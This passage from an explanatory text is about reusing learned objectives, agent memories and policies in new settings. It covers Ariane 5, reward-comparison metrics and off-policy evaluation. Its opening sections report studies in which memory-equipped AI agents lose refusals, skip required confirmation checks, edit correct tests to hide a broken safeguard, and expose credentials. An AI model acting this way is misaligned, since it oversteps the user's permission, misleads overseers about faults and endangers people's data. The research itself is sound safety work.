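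The effect of a stored lesson depends on whether the setting has changed since the agent learned it. In *Experience Rot*, some agents had to use a tool whose documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning. Agents with no experience of the tool succeeded in 63% of runs. Experience of the current version raised this to 100%, while experience of an earlier version lowered it to 23%, a drop far too large to be chance. Agents with either kind of experience rarely looked anything up first. When told to read back the stored result after each change, agents with experience of the earlier version succeeded in 69% of runs, but needed more than three times as many model calls as agents with experience of the current version.

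Lee and colleagues took most of their test tasks from the same environments as the training runs, so many of the lessons probably still applied. The low regression they reported may not hold in a workplace whose tools or rules have changed.

### Safety after ordinary work

A lesson that improves an agent's work can also make the agent less cautious. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent do three rounds of ordinary software repairs and write down strategies. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without the strategies in its prompt.

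| Prompt | Refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Stored strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| Stored strategies, labelled as reference only | 66.9% | 13.1% |

Refusals fell by 45 percentage points while successful attacks rose by 20, so many of the lost refusals did not lead to a successful attack. Because the experiment had no comparison prompt with unrelated coding advice, it cannot show whether the content of the lessons weakened the refusals or whether any long technical prompt would have.

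In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each listing past actions and the feedback on them. In one medical case, the agent responded to a gunshot victim by offering reassurance and advising deep breaths. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all gave unsafe answers in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none of the seven models tested gave any unsafe answers, so the histories caused the failures. However, the researchers wrote the histories to make a harmful shortcut look successful.

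In one simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent built up its own history. Its behaviour stayed stable until about round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it seems to have learned that refunds earn good ratings. The timing means little because this was one simulated history with ten test questions at each check, but the result shows how an agent can turn a single piece of feedback into a general rule.

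Reused workflows can cause problems even when they store no lessons. Shao and colleagues used a program to find the arrangement of model calls that scored best on ordinary coding problems. The resulting workflow made three separate attempts and then chose one. When the researchers used it on harmful requests, refusals fell from 36% to 6%. The selection step favoured detailed answers, which is reasonable for ordinary code but dangerous when the most detailed answer is also the most harmful.

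*The Memory Trap* tested more recent models. During minor coding chores, users told agents to stop asking for confirmation, and the agents wrote notes about this instruction. The researchers then gave the agents high-stakes tasks that called for a check first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the check in 66–81% of runs with a note, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35–58%. Both did so in under 1% of runs without memory.

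In 93% of 599 rated notes, agents recorded broader permission than the user had given. They still acted without checking in 10–60% of runs when they received the original conversation instead of a note, so they were generalising too far when reading as well as when writing.

In another experiment, agents first updated outdated tests for software that worked correctly. In later tasks, the test was right and a security check or other safeguard was broken. Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test to hide the fault in 82% of runs when it had its notes, 3% when it had no memory, and 1% when it had the original record. Keeping the original record helped much more here than in the confirmation experiment. The researchers chose all of these later tasks to lie outside the notes' proper scope, so the figures do not measure how often such failures happen in daily use.

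### Whether risk grows as memory fills

Counting an agent's mistakes over several months can be misleading because its work may change during that time. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email assistant that worked through an Enron employee's mailbox as the company approached collapse. The messages became more sensitive, and violations accumulated whether or not the assistant had memory.

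They therefore froze the memory after every 200 messages and gave the agent the same 40 queries each time, without storing the answers. A violation counted as memory-induced only if three conditions held:

- A judge model rated the reply with memory as unsafe.
- It rated a matching reply without memory as safe.
- The unsafe content was traceable to something the agent had retrieved.

The messages came from a simulated medical practice, a simulated university registrar and real Enron mailboxes. The rate rose as memory filled for most of the eight designs. It reached about 30–50% in the two simulations for designs that search widely through old messages, but often stayed at 10–20% for one that keeps only recent messages. Most of the rise remained when the researchers shuffled the messages, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order.

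The rates are too high to take literally. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose some of their queries because they had caused violations in a pilot, and they found lower rates with randomly chosen queries. Of the 161 sampled violations that the judge had attributed to memory, a human reviewer confirmed only 81.

The researchers argue that the judge's errors raise all the rates equally and so cannot create a trend. That is not certain, because the judge wrongly flagged 17% of safe replies with memory but only 5% of those without it, and false alarms could become more common as memory grows. On the Enron messages, however, the judge made few errors and the trend still appeared.

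A further experiment did not use the judge. Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted recognisable passwords and keys on the computers of agents that handle developers' chores, then searched the agents' output for them. Each agent had a note describing a routine that could expose these credentials, and the researchers varied only how much unrelated, harmless material surrounded it. Exposure increased with the amount of material in all seven combinations of model and platform. With the most material, and only 20 tests per combination, GPT-5.4 exposed credentials in two tests (10%) on one platform and six (30%) on the other.

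### Misleading memories and biased feedback

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents resist bad lessons already in their memory. It mixes correct entries with misleading ones, such as one that describes a remedy that worked but doesn't say who should avoid it. Because these entries are misleading by design, the benchmark doesn't measure how often ordinary work produces bad lessons.

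The benchmark has 108 question-answering cases and 83 workflow cases, in which the agent uses tools. Each case has three rounds of related queries, and the agent's answers go into its memory after each round. The table shows the share of unsafe responses in each round for the models that Xie and colleagues also tested without memory.

| Model and task | No memory, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | With memory, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
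|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, questions | 51% / 72% / 67% | 85% / 92% / 90% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, questions | 43% / 61% / 65% | 84% / 81% / 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions | 27% / 32% / 21% | 67% / 55% / 55% |
| Qwen3-32B, workflows | 78% / 83% / 89% | 77% / 87% / 89% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, workflows | 77% / 84% / 88% | 78% / 81% / 84% |

Misleading memories clearly did harm in the question-answering cases but made almost no difference in the workflow cases. The workflow rates also rose from round to round without memory, so the later queries were probably harder. Without the no-memory control, the rise would have looked like an agent becoming less safe as its memory developed.

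Gemini's unsafe rate on third-round questions rose from 55% to 80% when simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution. Without this biased feedback, a tool for correcting stored entries lowered the rate to 14%, but the agent could also search the web in those cases, which may account for part of the improvement.

The gains were smaller in the workflow cases, which had the correction tool but no web search. Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate in the third round fell from 89% to 81%. The model was also unsafe 89% of the time with no memory, so the tool must have done more than undo the misleading entries. It may have made the model more careful in general.

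## Checking an objective before it is reused

Someone who plans to reuse an objective can look for inherited assumptions before a system acts on them. Checks that need only documents and arithmetic are a sensible start. Trials in the target setting are best left until last, because mistakes there can do real damage.

### Recording what the source setting fixed

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from an older rocket, Ariane 4.

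The software aligned the rocket's motion sensors before launch but kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the extra time let a crew restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without repeating the alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. Crews used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

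One of the alignment calculations produced a number related to horizontal velocity, which the software converted to a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number could not get that high in the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The back-up unit shut down, and the main unit, which ran the same software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The flight computer then treated the main unit's error data as flight data and swivelled the engines to correct a deviation that had not happened.

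The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. To limit the computer's workload, they left the other three unprotected, because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The project partners agreed to this, but the code did not refer to the reasons, and the board found that the volume of documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory.

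The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives, and check these against the limits of the equipment. It also wanted trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. The same approach works for an objective. For the delivery robot, a record might look like this:

| What the source fixed | Value | Where it came from | What to do before reuse |
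|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slip, p | 0.05 | A dry warehouse floor | Measure the new floor |
| Cost of a slip, c | 20 | The usual cargo | Ask the owner of the new cargo |
| Cost of the long route | 6 | Distance and energy use | Measure the new route |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | A short trial | Ask how long the robot will stay |

A record is more useful if it also states when the old choice remains right. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers usually list threats, or things that could make a result fail elsewhere, but rarely state the assumptions under which it would carry over. They suggest that threats are safer to mention because an explicit assumption invites criticism. "The floor may be different" is a threat, whereas "The short route is better as long as p × c is below 4" is an assumption that anyone can check. It holds for the damp floor but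 not for the wet floor or the fragile cargo.

A neural network rarely comes with a condition this simple. Its developers can still record the range of each quantity in training and treat anything outside that range as untested. This doesn't help with quantities that nobody thought to record. Even a known assumption can get lost if its justification is kept separate from the code, as happened with Ariane.

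### Finding where plausible objectives disagree

Measuring the target doesn't settle what the objective should be there. As explained earlier, the robot's choice at p = 0.05 leaves both 20 and 70 as plausible values of c. Suppose that p is 0.1 at the new site. The short route is now better only if c is below 40, and the two candidates disagree:

| Choice at p = 0.1 | Loss per trip if c = 20 | Loss per trip if c = 70 |
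|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0 | 3 |
| Long route | 2 | 0 |

The engineer can choose a route without knowing the exact value of c by asking the cargo's owner whether a slip would cost more or less than 40, or whether they would accept one slip in ten trips to save 4 on every trip. If nobody can answer, the long route limits the largest possible loss to 2, which is the reasoning behind minimax regret. An answer of "less than 40" is enough to choose a route on this floor but not on the wet floor, where the choice depends on whether c is below 10.

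For a larger task, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect several objectives that fit the evidence from the source.
2. Find the best policy for each in a model of the target.
3. Calculate how much each policy would lose if one of the other objectives were correct.
4. Ask a person about the disagreement with the largest loss, or run a test that would settle it.

Active choice of dynamics, described earlier, uses similar reasoning to decide where an expert should give the next demonstration. The aim here is narrower because only disagreements that affect the target matter.

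Removing the best option is one simple way to expose a disagreement between a learned objective and the user's preferences. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, until A becomes unreachable. It then goes to C, the user's last choice.

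Changing the transition law can also make the best policies of two reward functions differ. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a small grid. If every move succeeds, both have the same best policy. If the agent may slip, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour that loses 1 point to avoid the risk of a fall that loses 4. An engineer who doesn't know how likely slips are in the target setting can repeat the comparison over a range of slip probabilities.

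Agreement between candidate reward functions is weak evidence if they share a source. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping similar reward functions learned with different methods or data, and having more confidence in the larger groups. But if none of the training data include lava, every method may produce a reward function that doesn't penalise it, and the candidates will then all favour a route that crosses it.

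### EPIC: comparing rewards without training a policy

Researchers usually test a learned reward function by training a policy on it and scoring that policy by the true reward. This is slow, and a poor score may mean only that training failed. A good score can also mislead, as in the example with states A, B and C. Gleave and colleagues therefore developed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions directly.

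The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a coverage distribution, the mix of transitions on which to compare the rewards. Each transition consists of a state s, an action a and a next state s′.
2. Remove any potential shaping from each reward function R by calculating

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

   where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently.
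3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over the coverage distribution.
4. Convert it to a distance:

   EPIC distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The second step works because a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) also changes the averages, and the changes cancel. For example, raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers R(s, a, s′) by 1 but raises −E[R(s, A, S′)] by 1. Correlation does not depend on scale, so multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change the distance either. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Path and Cliff are 0.27 apart, although they lead to the same behaviour when the agent never slips.

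In the earlier example of a reward with the wrong sign, the true reward was 1 for each step in state 1 and 0 for each step in state 0, and a program recovered its negative. If both states are equally common in the averages and γ = 0.9, the adjusted true reward is +0.45 for any move to state 1 and −0.45 for any move to state 0. The adjusted recovered reward has the opposite signs. The correlation between the two is therefore −1 and the distance is 1, the maximum, even though both rewards fitted Expert A's behaviour perfectly.

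EPIC doesn't use a transition law, so one distance can apply to many settings. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from using the best policy for one reward, when the other is correct, is at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

Here K is the maximum factor by which any transition can be more frequent under the two best policies than in the coverage distribution. The guarantee is loose. With K = 10, a reward size of 1 and γ = 0.9, a distance of only 0.01 limits the loss to 16, while the largest possible loss is 20 if all rewards are between −1 and 1.

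The measured distances are more informative than the bound. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards in a maze where an agent must get around a wall, then trained new policies on those rewards in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. They also wrote a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. The table shows each reward's distance from the true one under three coverage distributions, and the trained policies' returns under the true reward. Returns nearer zero are better.

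| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from an expert, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
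| Inferred from an expert, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Except for Mirage, rewards with a small distance also had a good return in both mazes. The two rewards inferred from an expert would have passed a simpler test, which is to score the policies that the inference method trains at the same time. Those policies scored between −5.0 and −5.5 in the original maze. The rewards failed only when a new policy, trained from scratch, visited other states.

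With the Mirage reward, the measured distance is negligible if the coverage distribution misses the states that matter. Random moves seldom reach the spot with the misleading reward, and expert moves almost never do. A mixture of the two gets around the wall and then wanders, so it reaches the spot often enough to reveal the problem. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but someone still has to decide which transitions are plausible at the new site.

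### DARD and STARC: adding the transition law

EPIC's averages combine states at random, so they include impossible moves. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward function may give arbitrary values for such moves, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the transition law, so nearly all the moves it uses are possible.

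Wulfe and colleagues used two measures of the distance between reward functions, EPIC and DARD, in a task where an agent had to avoid bouncing balls. They compared the true reward with one that was equivalent for possible moves and random for impossible ones. The distance was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. Policies trained on the second reward did at least as well as those trained on the true one, so DARD was the useful measure here.

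In a test with a simulated robot arm, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly but put them at nearly the same distance from the true reward, 0.05 and 0.06, although policies trained on them scored 82 and 33. A small DARD distance therefore does not by itself show that a reward is safe to use. DARD also works poorly where neighbouring moves all earn similar rewards. It assumes that the transition law will stay much the same after deployment, which may not hold when an objective is reused in a different setting.

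Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, tie the comparison explicitly to one setting. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics adjust each reward function, divide it by its overall size and then measure the distance. One version of the adjustment is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

where V is the value of a fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, and the average is over the next states S′ that the transition law allows after action a. The result is how much better or worse each action is than that policy's average. This removes shaping, and also any shift of reward between the possible outcomes of a single action, which EPIC and DARD don't remove.

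A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in that setting. Skalse and colleagues prove a limit on the loss from switching to any policy that the wrong reward rates at least as highly:

loss ≤ U × (highest possible value − lowest possible value) × distance

Both values are measured by the true reward, and U is a constant for the setting. They also prove a lower limit of the same form, so a large distance means that some such switch would lose a lot of value. EPIC has no such lower limit, and its upper limit depends on the size of the rewards rather than the range of values that policies can achieve. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD.

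The choice of transition law can reverse the conclusion. In the wrong-sign example, Expert A's actions have no effect on the next state, so every policy is equally good under either reward, and the STARC distance between the rewards is zero. In the new setting, actions do affect the next state, and the distance between the same two rewards is at its maximum. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the new environment's transition law, which requires measuring it or at least being able to sample from it.

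Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random decision problems, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the equivalent STARC metric. In a larger, continuous task, the STARC estimates put four rewards in the expected order but were far from the correct values. A reward equivalent to the true one had an estimated distance of about 0.9 instead of 0, while the exact negative had 1.7. For large tasks, it is therefore safer to use the measure to rank candidates than to set a pass mark.

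All three measures need a trusted reward function for comparison, and one is rarely available outside benchmarks. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead scores a reward function by how closely its ranking of whole trajectories matches the correct ranking. The paper uses a known reward to produce the correct ranking, but people could produce it by judging recorded trips. The recordings would have to include the events that matter, such as a fall with fragile cargo.

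### Estimating results from logs in the target setting

If another system already works in the target setting, its logs may show how the reused policy would do there. This is called off-policy evaluation. A standard estimator gives each logged action a weight:

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ [ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) ] × rᵢ

Here n is the number of logged actions, xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ is the action taken and rᵢ is the reward. The new policy is π, and π₀ is the policy that produced the logs. Actions that π would take more often than π₀ count for more.

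Suppose a robot on the wet floor has made 100 trips, choosing the short route with probability 0.2. It took the short route 20 times, at an average reward of −10, and the long route 80 times, at −6. The average in the logs is −6.8. An engineer wants to know how a policy that always takes the short route would do. Each short trip gets a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5 and each long trip gets 0, so the estimate is

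(20 × 5 × −10 + 80 × 0 × −6) / 100 = −10

This is correct, and finding it did not require running the new policy. But the estimate becomes erratic if the logs contain few relevant actions. If the old robot took the short route with probability 0.01, and did so once in 100 trips, that trip has a weight of 100. The estimate is then −2 if the robot stayed upright on that trip and −22 if it slipped. In tasks with many steps, the weights of the steps multiply, so ten steps with a weight of 2 each give a total weight of 1,024.

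If the old robot never took the short route, the method fails completely, because every logged trip has a weight of zero and the estimate is therefore 0. Since all the real rewards are negative, a program that picks the policy with the highest estimate would pick the one it has no data on. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the error equals the reward the new policy would collect from the missing actions, with the sign reversed. Here the error is +10, and more logs of the same kind would not reduce it.

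They compare three remedies:

- Forbid actions that never appear in the logs.
- Fill the gaps with rewards predicted from similar cases.
- Allow only policies that seldom take unlogged actions.

They found the last of these especially effective and convenient. But if the engineer specifically wants to know about the missing action, none of these remedies answers that question. *DOLCE* (2025) makes a similar point about common statistical fixes, which can stabilize an estimate by changing the population it describes.

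The engineer may be able to estimate only a range. If the engineer knows only that a slip lowers the reward by 20, the short route's average reward could be anywhere from −2 to −22, which is too wide a range to compare usefully with −6. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow such ranges by assuming that similar cases have similar average rewards, and calculate the highest and lowest values consistent with the logs. The result depends on how similar the engineer assumes those rewards are. These methods, like the policy-reuse algorithms, don't correct wrong rewards in the records.

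### Reweighting for a different population

Sometimes the source has good experimental results and the target differs mainly in who is there. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect transportable if it is possible to work out its size in a new population from experiments elsewhere and observations of that population. In the simplest case, the transport formula is

effect in target = Σ (effect in group z at the source) × (share of group z in the target)

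Suppose an assistant asks a clarifying question before it acts. In experiments, the question adds 10 points of benefit for beginners and 2 for experts, but the time it takes subtracts 5 points for every user.

| Setting | Beginners | Experts | Average benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 80% | 20% | 8.4 | +3.4 |
| Target | 20% | 80% | 3.6 | −1.4 |

The habit is worth keeping at the source but not at the target, although nothing has changed for any individual user. The calculation also suggests that asking only beginners would be better than dropping the question, with an average gain of 1 point per user at the target.

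The formula is valid only if the effect within each group is the same in both places. If beginners at the target have a helpful colleague nearby, the question may be worth only 4 points to them, and the average benefit falls to 2.4. The false-alarm rate of the sepsis alert described earlier differed between hospital systems, so adjusting only for how common sepsis was would have given wrong predictions.

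Pearl and Bareinboim's more general method begins with a causal diagram that shows which variables affect which others and where the two populations may differ. Before collecting any data, researchers can apply a set of algebraic rules to the diagram to determine whether the effect can be transported and, if so, what they need to measure in each population. The diagram has to come from knowledge of the subject, because observational data alone cannot establish its causal assumptions.

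### Held-out settings and limited trials

Calculations on a model can miss errors in the model, so the system also needs tests in settings that its developers did not use for training. The tests should vary whatever the record lists as going to change, because a robot that copes with a slippery floor may still fail when someone replaces its camera. Training on situations similar to a test can also make the test unreliable, as the blackmail scenarios showed.

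Tests before reuse must include the reused part itself. Ariane 5's engineers simulated many complete flights, but they replaced the motion-sensing units with a software stand-in. The inquiry board accepted their technical reasons, such as the difficulty of producing precise enough test signals, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had proved the units fit for the new rocket. After the accident, simulations with the units' real software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

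The next step is a limited trial in the target setting, with few machines, low stakes and a person able to intervene. Its main weakness is that it reveals little about rare events. If the robot makes 100 trips without slipping, its chance of a slip on each trip could still be as high as 3%, because a robot with that chance would complete 100 trips without slipping about 5% of the time. With cargo worth 1,000, the short route is better only if p is below 0.004, and establishing that with the same confidence would take about 750 trips without a slip. The engineer can run those trips with worthless cargo of the same weight and ask the owner what a slip would cost.

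Some problems also appear only at full scale, like the queue of confirmation requests in San Francisco. The operator could have imitated that queue in a small trial by delaying the replies.

### Asking for help

Even a careful trial leaves some situations untested, so a system may need a way to hand a decision to a person when it meets such a situation. This requires a signal that the situation is unfamiliar, someone who can answer, and something safe for the system to do while it waits.

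Whether a system should ask for help depends on how much is lost by waiting for a reply, which can differ between settings. In the dark-signal example, asking was worthwhile only if the reply came within 20 seconds. A system that asks for help should therefore check how long replies currently take.

The signal for when to ask is harder to get right. A policy that has learned the wrong aim, such as running to the right in CoinRun, may show no uncertainty, because the features it learned to rely on have not changed. An agent could instead ask whenever several plausible objectives recommend different actions. Inverse reward design could supply those objectives, within the limits described earlier.

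Monitoring what a system observes can also miss a change. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left in 70% of runs, with a camera that shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left in only 30% of runs, but the camera image is mirrored, so the agent still observes "left" 70% of the time. A monitor that counted only these observations would miss the change, even though the image would move the wrong way as soon as the agent moved.

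### The portability trap

Most of these checks begin with a list of states, actions and groups, and can't detect a difference that the list leaves out. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) call one form of this problem the portability trap, in which people reuse a technical solution designed for one social context without understanding how it could mislead or do harm in another. They argue that computer science encourages this by treating reusable code as better code. For example, the same classification software can predict who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee.

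Mistakes have very different consequences in hiring and in court. If a hiring program wrongly approves an applicant, the employer may waste an interview. If a court's program wrongly labels a defendant as high-risk, that person may stay in jail. Institutions also respond to predictions in different ways. A developer may guarantee that certain risk thresholds keep racial disparities below some limit. But judges sometimes ignore the scores or depart from them in biased ways, and then the guarantee no longer applies to what happens to defendants.

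A supporter of formal methods could reply that these are ordinary differences in the reward function and the transition law, and that a better model would include the judge. Selbst and colleagues accept that designers can model more of the institution, but they point out that the system then fits that institution and is no longer portable. Even two courts that do the same work may have different concerns about fairness. Selbst and colleagues also consider standard transfer-learning methods too limited, because these methods represent a change of context only as a change in the data's statistics.

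The calculations are still useful despite this objection. The penalty for a slip at which the robot should change routes is the same whatever else the engineer has overlooked, and a disagreement between two candidate rewards is still worth resolving. But good results on every calculation are weak evidence that the engineer checked everything that matters. Open-ended trials and conversations with people who work in the target setting are more likely to reveal an omission, because they can bring up facts that the model does not represent.

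Omissions can begin well before anyone writes a reward function. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) examined the requirements in a tender for a system to make recommendations in public employment services. They call leaving out context that matters "misabstraction", and show how it spreads from one level, such as the institution, to others, such as daily operations and the algorithm. One tender can't show how common this is, but Ariane 5 had a similar problem, since its trajectory was missing from the specification that the supplier and the testers worked from. The inquiry board recommended that people from outside the project join reviews of specifications, code and justifications, and that they examine the arguments themselves, not just confirm that the checks had been done.
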